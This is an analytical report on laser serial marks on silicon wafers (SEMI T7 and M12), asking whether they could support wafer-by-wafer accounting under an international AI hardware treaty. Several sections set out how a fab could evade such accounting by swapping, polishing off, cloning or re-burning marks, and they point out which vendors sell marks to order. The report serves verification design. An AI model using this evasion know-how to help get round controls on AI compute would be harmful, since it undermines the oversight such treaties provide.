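# Laser serial marks on silicon wafers, and whether they could support wafer-by-wafer accounting under an AI treaty

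## What a wafer serial number is, and what a treaty would need from it

A silicon wafer is a thin disc of very pure, single-crystal silicon on which manufacturers build computer chips. Intel's *Explaining Common Chip Terms* describes a modern wafer as 300 mm across and 0.775 mm thick, about as thick as a credit card. The company that makes the wafer burns a short serial number into it with a laser, normally on the back near the edge. This serial number, called the supplier mark, lets the wafer maker and the chip plant tell apart thousands of wafers that look the same.

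Such marks are ordinary factory practice. SEMI, the industry association whose voluntary standards define them, first published a serial format in 1988 and added T7, a specification for a machine-readable dot code on the back of the wafer, in 1997. Using the marks for arms control would be new. An agreement that limits AI hardware would need a way to count the chips each party makes, and a full account of wafers might provide it. Whether the supplier's serial could support that account depends first on what happens to a wafer between the crystal and the finished chip.

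### From crystal to chip

Most wafers start as silicon melted in a crucible. In the Czochralski process, as the wafer maker Siltronic describes it, the maker dips a pencil-thin seed crystal into the molten silicon and slowly pulls the seed upward while rotating it. A single crystal, the ingot, grows from the seed. The maker grinds the ingot to the required diameter and cuts a notch down its side, so that every wafer has a small nick in its edge showing how the crystal is oriented. A web of fine wire then slices the ingot into hundreds of wafers in one pass.

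According to the wafer maker Siltronic, the laser mark on a wafer usually gives the supplier, some technical information and an individual wafer number. Siltronic lists marking right after slicing and edge rounding, before either face is finished. Lapping then grinds roughly ten micrometres off each side, and etching and polishing remove more. Makers polish 300 mm wafers on both sides, so a mark cut into either face at that stage has to be deeper than the layer the later steps remove from it.

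Finished wafers leave the supplier in a front-opening shipping box. Under SEMI's M31 specification, this box is not for use in chip production. The chip plant, or fab, moves the wafers into another carrier, commonly a front-opening unified pod (FOUP). The usual FOUP has 25 slots, though Entegris, which makes them, also sells a 13-slot version for bonded and thin wafers. The transfer matters for accounting because a label on the shipping box is no longer evidence about the wafers once the box has been emptied, whereas a mark in the silicon stays with the wafer.

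TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, receives boxes of blank wafers at a warehouse dock at each fab. In early 2020, it began to automate the path from dock to fab at its Fab 18A. It standardised the packing methods of 21 wafer providers so that machines could unpack the boxes inside the clean room. An inspector counting blank wafers as they arrive would find them in uniform boxes from a short list of suppliers.

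The next step is the wafer start, when a blank wafer enters production. Fabs start wafers in lots, groups of up to about 25 that travel together. *Semiconductor Fabs II*, part of a series by an engineer on the forum LessWrong, describes how the fab gives each new lot a lot number and a device name, then hands the lot over to the manufacturing execution system (MES), the fab's central software. The MES holds the list of steps for each lot, sends the lot to a free machine and records what was done there.

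A later part of the series, *Semiconductor Fabs III*, follows an imaginary lot 123 down the line. The author acknowledges not working in an advanced fab, but the outline is useful. Three wafers go ahead of the others as a trial, an engineer splits the lot into sublots for an experiment and later recombines them, and wafer 123-13 breaks. The fab identifies each wafer by lot number and position, so it can track all of this without the supplier's serial. The fab's identifier is linked to that serial only if the fab chooses to record the connection.

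Inside the fab, machines build up the circuits layer by layer. They deposit a material, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat. The wafer stays whole throughout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from IAPS, a policy institute. It also goes through repeated cleaning and chemical polishing. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* describes thousands of steps over several weeks. The patterned wafer then usually goes to a different facility, where a saw cuts it into dies, the individual chips. Workers test the dies and seal the good ones in packages. For AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models, a wafer yields dozens of usable dies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Once the wafer has been cut, no single surface remains that could carry its serial number.

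### Why count wafers at all

Proposals for international limits on AI largely rely on controlling hardware, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes, but finished hardware is hard to find once it has spread. The paper cites an Epoch AI survey that traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, leaving about 4.5 million untraced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours following chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chain is narrow. Counting wafers applies the same reasoning earlier in the chain. Every chip starts on a wafer, a standard object that an inspector can count before it is made into anything else. Each wafer holds dozens of AI dies, so there are far fewer wafers than chips to count. Chips are also hard to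 classify by sight, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges in explaining its clause on monitoring production from fabrication onward.

No public count of this kind exists today. The usual measure is wafer starts per month. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses it to measure capacity, meaning the most wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of chip type, die size or the share of dies that work. The OECD's *The chip landscape* takes its figures mainly from commercial databases and warns that they reflect informed industry assumptions rather than direct observation. The OECD thinks China's true capacity is probably higher than its estimate.

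Epoch AI instead estimates wafer output by dividing TSMC's wafer revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For the first quarter of 2025, this gives about 244,000 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whereas the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated 215,000. At two dozen usable dies per wafer, the 29,000-wafer difference would amount to about 700,000 dies. That margin is acceptable for market analysis but too large for a government trying to establish whether a rival has lost track of a few thousand wafers.

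The total number of wafers is a separate problem. TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) projected capacity for more than 10 million wafer starts a month across all 300 mm fabs. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that roughly 360,000 wafers a month were completed worldwide on the 3 and 5 nanometre processes that the leading accelerators use. Comparing capacity with completed wafers is rough, but it puts the wafers of most interest at under 4 percent of the total. A treaty could try to count only those, but the rest also start out as blank silicon discs.

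### Two ways to cheat

A party could break a limit on AI chips inside a known fab. For example, the fab could declare that it is making phone processors but print accelerators on some of the wafers. Even if every wafer were accounted for and every serial matched the supplier's records, wafer accounting would not reveal this unless someone could connect each wafer to the chips made from it. More crudely, the fab could start more wafers than it declares. Counting wafers would help in that case, provided the inspectors got the delivery figures from the suppliers and not from the fab.

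The other violation is a hidden fab. It might get wafers by diversion, in which someone moves declared wafers to an undeclared use, or it might buy wafers that a supplier made and never recorded. Inspectors can't read serials inside a plant they don't know exists, so serials could expose diversion only when wafers that a supplier shipped are missing from where they should be. That check can't detect unrecorded wafers. To detect those, the accounting would have to cover the wafer maker's own plant, including its ingots and slicing.

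Nuclear safeguards are divided in a similar way. Inspectors regularly verify declared accounts of material at declared facilities, and looking for secret facilities is a separate task, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

For now, known fabs look like a more pressing worry than covert ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. They are less confident that it would hold if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, because simpler fabs would then be enough.

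Some cases fall between these two. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that share a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. The fabs operate as a single clean room, but regulators treat them as separate sites, and the United States has put one of them, which works on advanced logic for AI chips, on its list of restricted companies. Neither building is secret, but a blank wafer delivered to one could cross to the other without passing a loading dock. A treaty that counted deliveries by building would have the same gap as the US restrictions.

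### Three jobs for a serial number

People want three different things from a serial number. The simplest is to identify an item so that someone can look up its history. SEMI designed the marks for this. The abstract of its M12 standard describes a code that links each wafer to its properties in a database, for tracking and control during manufacture. When a batch of chips fails, the fab wants to know which wafers they were made from and what else came from the same ingot or went through the same furnace.

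A second job is to account for a whole population of wafers with a wafer balance. Wafers received must equal the sum of those started, scrapped, returned and in stock. If a fab receives 10,000 wafers, starts 9,300, scraps 50, returns 50 and holds 600, the totals match. Now suppose the fab sends 200 of its stored wafers to a secret site and replaces them with 200 that no supplier ever recorded. The totals still match, but a list of serials would reveal the swap, because 200 known numbers would be missing and 200 unknown ones would have appeared. Detecting such swaps is the main thing serials could add to plain counting.

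The third job is to prove that an item is genuine. Accounting depends on this because the fab in the example could burn the 200 missing serials onto the replacement wafers, and then both the count and the list of serials would match. Nothing in the published descriptions of the SEMI marks suggests a defence against cloning (putting one wafer's serial on a second wafer) or re-marking (giving a wafer any serial other than its supplier's). The T7 dot code includes an error-checking and correcting code, but that guards against misreading a damaged mark. SEMI sells the specification to non-members for $193, so a well-formed mark is evidence that somebody followed the format and had a suitable laser. A likely treaty violator would have both the specification and the laser. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification would come from well-resourced states.

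### Five tests

To tell its own wafers apart, a fab only needs a serial number that is unique within the fab and stays readable for as long as the fab uses it. A treaty would require more, and its requirements can be stated as five tests.

1. The serial is unique. No two wafers, from any supplier in any year, may share one. Siltronic says that laser marking serves to identify "individual wafers or wafer batches", and a mark that names only the batch would fail.

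2. The serial stays on the wafer. It has to remain readable through all the heat, chemistry and polishing between the supplier's laser and the last point at which anyone needs to count. That last point may come late. At Intel's die-preparation plant in Kulim, Malaysia, as Tom's Hardware's *Inside Intel's CPU Packaging Factory* reports, workers first grind down the backs of some finished wafers, such as those for mobile processors, and the back is where the supplier mark normally sits.

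3. Nobody can move or copy the serial unnoticed. This covers both re-marking and cloning. It does not require that copying be impossible, only that an inspector with reasonable access would catch it.

4. An outsider can check the serial. An inspector needs to see the wafer, read the mark and compare it with a record that the inspected fab does not control. Fabs have commercial reasons to resist. Intel supplied video of other parts of its packaging operation to Tom's Hardware but none from Kulim's die-preparation area, where, the reporter noted, nearly all the equipment is proprietary.

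5. The serial links to what the wafer became. One wafer turns into dozens of accelerator dies or, for small chips, thousands, and some of those dies go in the bin. An accelerator in turn combines parts from several wafers: its logic dies, the stacked memory beside them, and the separate packaging wafer that joins them together. Koopmanschap and Barten want inspectors to follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. A wafer account would have to join that trail before the saw cuts the disc apart, and without the join it could show that a fab used its silicon while leaving open what the fab made from it.

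## The standard mark on a 300 mm wafer: SEMI T7 and M12

The standard mark on the back of a 300 mm wafer is a rectangle of laser-burned dots near the notch, about 4 mm long and 1 mm high. The mark, which SEMI's T7 standard defines, is a form of Data Matrix, a two-dimensional code also used on electronic parts and medicine packs. Cognex's *In-Sight 1700 Series Wafer Reader*, the manual for a camera that reads wafer marks, gives the format as 8 rows by 32 columns. A line of 12 letters and digits may appear beside the mark, and another SEMI specification, M1.15, covers the position of both. The manual's appendix, *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, lists this line as optional, so a wafer can follow the standard and carry nothing that a person could read without a camera and software.

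The symbol is small because SEMI wants the mark to intrude as little as possible on the wafer's fixed quality area, the part of the surface where the supplier's specifications apply. Twelve characters take up roughly 16 mm in the standard font and a quarter of that length in the dot code.

### What the twelve characters contain

Barcodesoft's *SEMI T7 Data Matrix Back Surface Marking*, a page from a company that sells marking software, describes three fields.

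| Characters | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Serial | The wafer supplier chooses it |
| 9 and 10 | Supplier code | SEMI's public list |
| 11 and 12 | Check characters | A calculation on the first ten |

Barcodesoft's software follows the T7 edition of March 2002. SEMI has made four technical revisions since then, most recently in 2016, so details may have changed.

With eight characters, each one of 26 letters or 10 digits, a single supplier code can cover 36⁸ serials, or about 2.8 trillion. If every 300 mm fab in the world bought wafers under that one code, the serials would last more than 23,000 years at the 10 million wafers a month that TechInsights projected. A supplier that used only digits would have 100 million serials, enough for ten months at that rate.

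In practice, a supplier might use some of the characters to encode other information, for instance by giving five characters to the ingot and three digits to the slice's position within it. That would still allow 60 million ingots of up to 1,000 wafers each, so there would be enough numbers to give every wafer its own serial.

### From characters to dots

In ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the international standard for Data Matrix, each cell of the grid represents one bit. A dark cell is a one and a light cell is a zero, or the reverse if the symbol is light on dark.

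Some of the cells hold no data and only help the reader decode the symbol. The left and lower edges form a solid L, which the reader uses to determine the symbol's size, orientation and distortion. Dark and light cells alternate along the other two edges, which lets the reader locate the rows and columns. The 8 by 32 format also has two columns of these non-data cells in the middle, which split the data into two blocks of 6 rows by 14 columns. That leaves 168 of the 256 cells for data, or 21 groups of eight bits, called codewords. Ten codewords carry the message and eleven carry error correction.

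Twelve letters and digits at one codeword each would not fit into ten. Data Matrix has a compact mode, called C40, that packs three characters into two codewords. It gives every digit a value from 4 to 13 and every capital letter a value from 14 to 39. Take an invented serial, K7300422. Its first three characters, K, 7 and 3, have the values 24, 11 and 7. The encoder combines them like this:

24 × 1600 + 11 × 40 + 7 + 1 = 38,848

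Dividing 38,848 by 256 gives 151 with a remainder of 192. In binary, these are 10010111 and 11000000. The laser burns a dot for each 1 and leaves a gap for each 0. Twelve characters take eight codewords this way. One more codeword switches the reader into the compact mode, so the full string uses nine of the ten available.

### How a damaged symbol stays readable

A method called Reed–Solomon coding calculates the eleven extra codewords from the ten that hold the message, so that any two valid symbols differ in at least 12 of their 21 codewords. If a scratch spoils five codewords, the damaged pattern differs from the original in five codewords and from any other valid symbol in at least seven, so the reader can restore the original. If six are spoiled, another valid symbol could be just as close, so correct restoration isn't guaranteed.

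Whether a damaged symbol can be read depends on where the damage falls as well as how much there is. One wrong dot spoils a codeword as much as eight do. The symbol can still be readable after a blemish wipes out 40 cells if they all belong to the same five codewords, but six bad dots in six different codewords can make it unreadable. Error correction does not cover the edges, and a reader that cannot find the L-shaped border may never reach the error-correction step.

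Error correction also makes a mark difficult to edit in place. To make a reader report a different serial, a forger would have to change at least seven codewords, and a laser can only add dots. It is easier to polish the mark off and burn a new, equally valid one.

### Check characters catch misreading

The human-readable line has no error correction, only a check that uses the last two of its 12 characters. GS1 (2018), the organisation behind retail bar codes, explains that a check digit can confirm that a string follows the rule but cannot show where an error is.

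According to Cognex, the checksum in a string that follows M12 consists of the eleventh character, a letter from A to H, and the twelfth, a digit from 0 to 7. That allows 64 pairs, so a random guess would be right about once in 64 tries. On its default setting, the reader counts a string that fails the check as a failed read. The reader must also get the same characters by several reading methods. Cognex says the reader ignores the checksum setting for the T7 symbol.

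The exact formula belongs to standards that SEMI sells, and the Cognex and Barcodesoft documents do not print it. A simpler rule, made up for illustration, produces the same kind of result. Take the serial K7300422 again and add QQ, a supplier code that SEMI has not assigned to anyone. Let each digit keep its value and let A to Z stand for 10 to 35. Multiply each value by its position in the string and add up the results:

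20×1 + 7×2 + 3×3 + 0×4 + 0×5 + 4×6 + 2×7 + 2×8 + 26×9 + 26×10 = 591

Dividing 591 by 64 leaves a remainder of 15, which is one eight and seven ones. Writing the number of eights as a letter, with A for zero, gives the check characters B7. The full string is K7300422QQB7. If a camera misreads the 3 as an 8, the total rises to 606, which gives the check characters D6. These don't match the B7 in the mark, so the reader detects the error.

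The same example shows why the check doesn't protect against forgery. The string passes even though neither the wafer nor the supplier exists. SEMI's real formula offers no more protection, and a forger doesn't need to know it. Barcodesoft's *SEMI OCR Font and SEMI M12/M13 standard* describes a program, included with a downloadable demo, that takes any ten-character string and returns its M12 check characters. The company's T7 software appends them automatically and exports the dot pattern as an image.

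By default, the Cognex reader accepts any letter or digit in the first ten positions, but a fab can restrict each position to certain characters, such as those in its usual suppliers' codes. This makes misreading less likely. It would also stop a forger who used the wrong supplier code, though a forger inside the fab would know which codes to use.

### Who assigns the codes

SEMI's *List of Wafer Supplier Identification Codes* (2026) contains about 245 of the 676 possible two-letter codes. SEMI maintains the list "for the convenience of the industry" and makes each company responsible for its own changes. A request can be as brief as the *Publication Improvement Proposal (PIP) Submission Form* that Good (2015) submitted for SunEdison, with the text "SunEdison - PV" and an attachment. PV is now SunEdison's code.

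Many codes refer to a single plant, so an inspector could use the mark to identify the plant whose records need checking. The Japanese wafer maker SEH has eleven codes, including separate ones for its operations in Scotland, Taiwan and Malaysia (the code for Malaysia is UK). But the list also keeps codes from decades of corporate changes. SUMCO, another large Japanese supplier, has more than a dozen, many inherited from its predecessors and companies it absorbed. Taisil, a Taiwanese wafer maker, has three, two as a branch of GlobalWafers and one as a SunEdison company. SEMI warns that some of the listed companies no longer exist. Inspectors would have to ask the suppliers which codes are still in use, and treat a new wafer with a defunct company's code as suspect.

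A company can have a supplier code without growing silicon crystals. Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and the laser equipment maker LPKF all have codes, as does at least one reclaim company, which cleans used wafers so that fabs can reuse them. A chipmaker under inspection could therefore be entitled to its own supplier code. A treaty would need a shorter list, limited to plants that inspectors had visited.

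A serial is unique only if no two suppliers share a code and no supplier uses the same eight characters twice under one code. SEMI's list keeps suppliers from sharing codes, but neither the list nor the public summaries of T7 and M12 mention any register of serials, any audit or any penalty for reuse. Suppliers have a commercial reason to avoid reusing serials, because two wafers with the same serial in one fab would confuse the customer's records. That reason is much weaker when the two wafers go to different customers or are made ten years apart.

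### How the standards developed

The dot code is the newest of several marks, and the older ones are still around.

| Standard | Mark | Wafers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| M12 | 12 characters | 100 to 200 mm, later also used for the optional line on 300 mm | First published 1988, revised May 2023 |
| M13 | 18 characters, including crystal properties | 100 to 200 mm | First published 1988, revised May 2023 |
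| T1 | Bar code on the back | 125 mm and larger | Edition of 1995 |
| T7 | Dot code, 8 by 32 | 300 and 450 mm | First published 1997, revised May 2016, reapproved 2022 |

M12 and M13 were very similar at first. According to SEMI (2023), the M13 mark records an identification number, the wafer's origin, its approximate electrical resistivity, the element added to make it conduct and the direction in which the crystal grew. M12 leaves out the crystal properties and relies on a database for them. In a September 2020 SEMI notice, *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*, Nguyen reported that suppliers and users could not see why there were two standards. (Nguyen dates both to 1989, but SEMI's revision histories start in 1988.) A task force planned to move everything in M12 into M13 and then withdraw M12, but SEMI published a new revision of each in May 2023,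 and its store still lists both as current.

The T1 bar code was an earlier attempt at a machine-readable mark. Barcodesoft's *BC-412 Code Software* gives its width as 13.2 to 29.04 mm, including the blank margins. Each character consists of four bars of equal width spread over 12 positions. Boxshot's *BC412 Barcode* says the equal widths make the bars easier to read on a wafer's surface. T7's dot code is at most a third as wide and can still be read when part of it is damaged.

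T7 has been stable for a decade. SEMI's reapproval in 2022 left the 2016 text in force, and the underlying Data Matrix format is an open international standard. The 2024 edition of the Data Matrix standard made the previously optional rectangular symbols mandatory. Inspectors could reasonably expect to bring their own camera and software to a fab and read the marks without the fab's help.

### What the standards leave open

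T7 is a voluntary standard that defines a code that "can be used" to mark wafers. The public summaries of the standard do not require suppliers to mark every wafer or fabs to refuse unmarked ones. The purchase order presumably determines whether a particular shipment carries marks. A treaty could make marking a condition of sale and use the format T7 already defines.

Neither T7 nor M12 specifies how to make the mark, although T7 assumes that a laser burns the dots one by one. Two wafers could therefore have valid marks of very different depths, and depth affects how long a mark survives.

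The supplier also chooses the order of the serials. If it numbers wafers in sequence, an inspector can spot a missing wafer from the gap, but a forger can invent plausible serials by continuing the sequence. If the supplier picks serials at random and keeps the list private, invented serials are easy to catch. For example, if it has issued 100 million of the 2.8 trillion possible serials, a made-up serial would match a real one about once in 28,000 tries. Suppliers could adopt random numbering without changing the standard, but it would not stop a forger who copied a serial from a real wafer.

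Catching invented numbers also depends on access to the supplier's list, which the standards don't give anyone a right to see. The M12 summary mentions only "an appropriate database system", without saying who runs it, how long the records last or who may see them. A supplier and its customer can settle these points in a contract, but an inspector would need the treaty to settle them.

Finally, the mark has no room for a digital signature, which a supplier could use to prove that it issued the mark. A signature is a block of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and a common type takes 64 bytes. The T7 symbol holds ten bytes, and the 12 characters already use nine. A square Data Matrix of 36 by 36 cells could hold both the serial and a signature, but with T7's dot spacing it would be 4.5 mm on each side, more than four times as tall as the present mark.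 Even then, the signature would prove only that the supplier had issued that serial, since anyone who copied the mark onto another wafer would copy the signature too.

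## Cutting, removing and replacing the mark

The work needed to remove a supplier mark depends mainly on the depth of its dots, which T7 leaves to the wafer maker. Patents give the most detailed public account of how makers choose that depth.

### How a wafer maker burns the mark

*Method of producing laser-marked silicon wafer and laser-marked silicon wafer* (2022), a US patent, gives an example using a 300 mm wafer. The inventor sliced the wafer from an ingot and then fired a laser at its back, near the edge. More power makes a hole wider but not deeper, so the number of pulses sets the depth. Each pulse dug about 4 micrometres into the silicon, and a deep dot took 14 pulses. The first seven had a wide beam and made a hole about 110 micrometres across. The other seven had a narrower beam and dug a second hole, about 65 micrometres across, in the floor of the first.

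The wafer then went into a strong solution of sodium hydroxide, which dissolved 15 micrometres of silicon. Finally, polishing pads took 5 micrometres off each side. The dots described in the patent are 116 micrometres across and 58 micrometres deep, a depth equal to 7.5 percent of the thickness of a standard wafer.

Polishing lowers the wafer's surface but not the floor of the hole that forms each dot, so the dot loses a micrometre of depth for every micrometre polished away. Etching liquid eats into the floor as well as the surface, so the dot loses much less depth.

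The inventor used two beam widths to prevent a raised rim. A laser pulse melts the silicon and leaves a ring of it around the hole. Etching removes that ring, but another forms during polishing. The inventor thinks this is probably because abrasive grains in the polishing liquid fall into the hole, leaving too few at its edge to wear the silicon down as fast as elsewhere. On a comparison wafer with 14 pulses of a single width, the finished rim was more than 50 nanometres high (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre). The two-step dots had no rim, and their edges sat slightly below the surface. Such small bumps matter to a fab. *Semiconductor wafer and a method for manufacturing a semiconductor wafer*, a Toshiba patent (Iwase and Nadahara, 2007), points out that an uneven back can blur the focus when the fab prints a pattern on the front.

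Patent Leaderboard's *Yoichiro Hirakawa*, a listing of the inventor's patents, shows that the two-step patent belongs to the wafer maker SUMCO. SUMCO probably also filed *Silicon Wafer with Laser Mark and Manufacturing Method of the Same* (2026), a US application published in March. The evidence for this is strong but circumstantial. The application cites an earlier Japanese filing by the same applicant for the idea that grains fall into the holes, and SUMCO's patent gives the same explanation in nearly the same words.

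### Deeper dots with flat walls

The dots in the 2026 application are 80 to 110 micrometres deep. The applicant wants the mark to stay legible if a fab later grinds away part of the marked face. The depth makes this plausible, but the examples do not include a reading test after grinding.

The examples deal with a different problem, films peeling away around deep holes. Fabs coat wafers with thin films and heat them, and stress builds up where a film crosses a sharp corner. The applicant put a 1-micrometre nitride film on three wafers with dots 88 to 100 micrometres deep and heated them rapidly to 1,000 °C. The film held on the two wafers whose holes had nearly round openings, but peeled away on the third, whose openings were almost square and 23 percent wider in one direction than in the other.

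Etching gives the opening its shape. Concentrated potassium hydroxide solution dissolves silicon faster in some crystal directions than in others, so a rough, round laser hole develops a flat floor and flat, sloping walls, called facets, along the crystal planes that dissolve most slowly. Too much etching makes the opening square. The applicant removes only 5 to 15 micrometres, which leaves an octagonal opening with rounded corners and walls at roughly 56 to 73 degrees to the surface.

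The rim also varies, and a genuine mark can have a high rim, a low rim or none. In the three examples, it was 10 to 20 nanometres high. The application covers rims below 25 nanometres, which keep the wafer flat. It also covers rims of 30 nanometres or more, which stop etching liquid from running out of the holes and etching the surface unevenly when the wafer leaves the tank.

### What the laser does to the crystal

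Etching after marking also repairs the crystal. In *Influence of Laser Marking on Silicon Wafer Properties*, a 1983 study published by the standards organisation ASTM, Christ and Maurantonio marked wafers and then oxidised them in a furnace to grow a layer of silicon oxide. Near unetched marks, they found dislocations (breaks in the regular stacking of the atoms) and slip, where whole planes of the crystal had shifted. Neither defect appeared when they etched the wafer after marking, in potassium hydroxide or acid. They also found slag around the dots, standing above the polished surface.

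X-ray images show that the crystal around a laser mark can stay strained after etching. *Method of Printing Laser Mark and Method of Producing Laser-Marked Silicon Wafer* (2022), the application for a second SUMCO patent, describes dots 55 micrometres deep made with infrared, green and ultraviolet lasers. Etching then removed 1.5, 12.5 or 50 micrometres from each side of the wafers, and polishing removed about 5 more. With the infrared and green lasers, the crystal around many dots was still strained after 12.5 micrometres of etching, but the strain was gone after 50. The ultraviolet laser, at 15,000 or more pulses a second, left no visible strain even with the lightest etch.

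These results are compatible, because Christ and Maurantonio looked for defects that develop in a furnace, while the X-ray images show strain that may never become a defect. According to the application, infrared lasers are the usual choice and current production etches away only several micrometres. If that is right, many supplier marks now in circulation are surrounded by strained silicon that extends more than 12.5 micrometres from the hole but less than 50.

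### Soft marks

Many laser marks are far shallower. Scaroni and McKee, who worked for a maker of marking lasers, report in *A close look at laser marking of silicon wafers* (1997) that hard marks from around 1980 were 5 to 20 micrometres deep and surrounded by splatter. As circuits shrank, fabs became less tolerant of loose particles, and the company developed a soft mark with dots about 70 micrometres wide and only 2.6 micrometres deep.

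A single pulse makes each of these dots. Cold silicon is fairly transparent to the laser's infrared light, which penetrates about 250 micrometres, but at 300 °C it absorbs the light within 36 micrometres. A short enough pulse heats the surface so fast that only about the top 2 micrometres melt, and the silicon flows and solidifies before any droplets fly off. *Processing study of laser marking on Si wafer* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2021) reports similar clean dots less than 2 micrometres deep, with a bump of up to 0.6 micrometres.

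A soft mark is cleaner than a hard one, but polishing soon wears it away. Iwase and Nadahara say that soft marks usually go on the front of the wafer and hard marks on the back, and report that repeated polishing flattens the soft ones. SVM, a Californian company that sells and processes wafers, offers soft marks 1 to 5 micrometres deep and hard marks 5 to 100 micrometres deep. A serial that has to last would need a hard mark, but even a hard mark can be as shallow as 5 micrometres, less than a tenth of the depth of SUMCO's.

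### What reclaim takes off

Wafers often lose silicon, and sometimes their marks, during reclaim. Besides the product wafers that become chips, a fab runs test wafers through its machines to check things such as film thickness and stray particles. *The move to 300-mm wafers* (Jensch and Thomson, 1998) puts the usual ratio at between one test wafer for every six product wafers and three test wafers for every product wafer. A reclaim firm strips the films off used test wafers, polishes them and sends them back. In 1998, a reclaimed 200 mm wafer cost about $40, and a new test wafer cost more than $80.

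Reclaimers try to remove as little silicon as possible, because the wafer eventually becomes too thin to use. *Process for recovering substrates*, a 1990s patent behind Kobe Steel's reclaim business, describes a cycle for 150 and 200 mm wafers that removes a total of 12 to 30 micrometres. Grinding away the films removes less than 5 micrometres from each face, etching removes a few more, and polishing removes 8 to 15 from one face. The reclaimer polishes the face opposite the mark, so marks 20 to 50 micrometres deep usually last until the wafer is scrapped. The patent presents this as an advantage, because fabs keep a history of each wafer to avoid spreading contamination.

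Reclaimed 300 mm wafers need both faces polished. *New Process for Reclaiming Test Wafers without Copper Contamination* (Suzuki, Takada and Kawai, 2007) describes a Kobe Steel process that includes a double-side polish, which wears down the marked face in every cycle. SEMI M38, *Specification for Polished Reclaimed Silicon Wafers* (1999, last reapproved in October 2023), notes that 300 mm wafers with supplier marks on the back sometimes need the mark burned again after one or more reclaim cycles, and an appendix covers how to do this. Re-marking is therefore an ordinary step with its own industry rules, and a second mark on a wafer is not in itself a sign of cheating.

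The number of reclaim cycles a wafer can go through depends on how much silicon each cycle removes. SVM's *Polishing & Reclaim* gives a maximum of five. At Kobe's 12 to 30 micrometres a cycle, five cycles would thin a 775-micrometre wafer to between 625 and 715 micrometres.

A thinned wafer has to meet different specifications depending on whether it is sold as new or reclaimed. SEMI's *Specification for Polished Single Crystal Silicon Wafers*, the standard for new wafers, excludes reclaimed ones and refers buyers to M38. Under M38, the customer can set some of the requirements, and others are set to the wafer's measurements when it arrived. The Kobe patent lists thickness tolerances of ±15 to ±50 micrometres for new 150 and 200 mm wafers. If the same range applied to 300 mm wafers, the thinnest acceptable new wafer would be 725 micrometres. *Reclaimed Dummy Test Film Silicon Wafers*, a listing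 on a trading site and weak evidence of general practice, offers reclaimed 300 mm wafers at 725 ± 25 micrometres.

The table applies those limits to a wafer that starts exactly 775 micrometres thick and has its whole back worn down to the bottom of the dots.

| Mark | Depth (micrometres) | Thickness left (micrometres) | Could pass as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mark described by Scaroni and McKee | 2.6 | 772 | New |
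| Hard mark of about 1980 | 5 to 20 | 755 to 770 | New, except at the tightest tolerance for the deepest marks |
| SUMCO's two-step mark | 58 | 717 | Reclaimed |
| Mark in the 2026 application | 80 to 110 | 665 to 695 | Neither |

A thickness specification would not stop a fab that wanted to cheat, because the fab is the customer and can accept any wafer its machines can handle. But the missing silicon can be evidence if the mark was deep. Thinning a wafer to remove a soft mark takes off less than the normal variation in thickness between wafers, whereas thinning it to remove every trace of a 100-micrometre mark leaves it plainly too thin. A treaty that relied on supplier marks would therefore have good reason to set a minimum mark depth.

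Making a mark unreadable is much easier than removing it, since a few damaged dots can be enough. But a spoiled mark is still visible, and an inspector could ask about it.

### Buying a new mark

Several firms sell standard marks to order. SVM's *Wafer Laser Marking Services* lists T7, M12 and M13 marks on wafers up to 300 mm and describes them as comparable in quality to those of the major wafer makers. Pure Wafer's *Laserscribe* offers the same three formats at depths of 5 to 65 micrometres, a range that includes SUMCO's 58. The company's *Wafer Reclaim* lists stripping, etching, lapping, laser marking, polishing and cleaning, so a customer can have an old surface removed and a new mark added in one visit.

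A fab may not need an outside firm. Scaroni and McKee reported in 1997 that fabs preferred to mark wafers themselves after the first processing steps, once they knew which product or customer a wafer was for. The laser work is also quick. Even if all 256 cells of a T7 symbol needed a dot of 14 pulses, the 3,584 pulses would take less than four seconds at 1,000 pulses a second, the rate of the 1997 soft-marking machine. At that rate, marking the 200 substitute wafers in the earlier swap example would take about 12 minutes, not counting handling.

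Wafer makers have also planned for re-marking during production. Kitagawa's patent *Marking method for semiconductor wafer*, now held by a SUMCO company, proposes putting two or more copies of a very small mark on each wafer. If polishing wears one away, the maker reads a surviving copy and burns the same identification at another spot. The new mark can include a digit showing how many times it has been reproduced. That digit would help inspectors, but the standard 12-character string has no field for it.

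Unreported re-marking could upset a wafer balance even when it was honest. If a reclaimer gave new serials to 200 wafers whose old ones were no longer legible, the change would look the same as a swap on the inspectors' list. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need a record from the reclaimer matching each old serial to its replacement, and such a record may not exist today. Semiconductor Digest's *300mm wafers* (1999) describes a process in which the reclaimer gave incoming material a tracking number that referred to the customer's shipment, then sorted the wafers into groups by the films on them. A treaty would have to require reclaimers to read every serial on arrival, before stripping or polishing destroyed it.

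### What a replacement could leave behind

The patents and studies describe genuine marks, and none compares them with forged ones. They suggest where an inspector might look, but how well any of these checks would work on a forged wafer can only be inferred.

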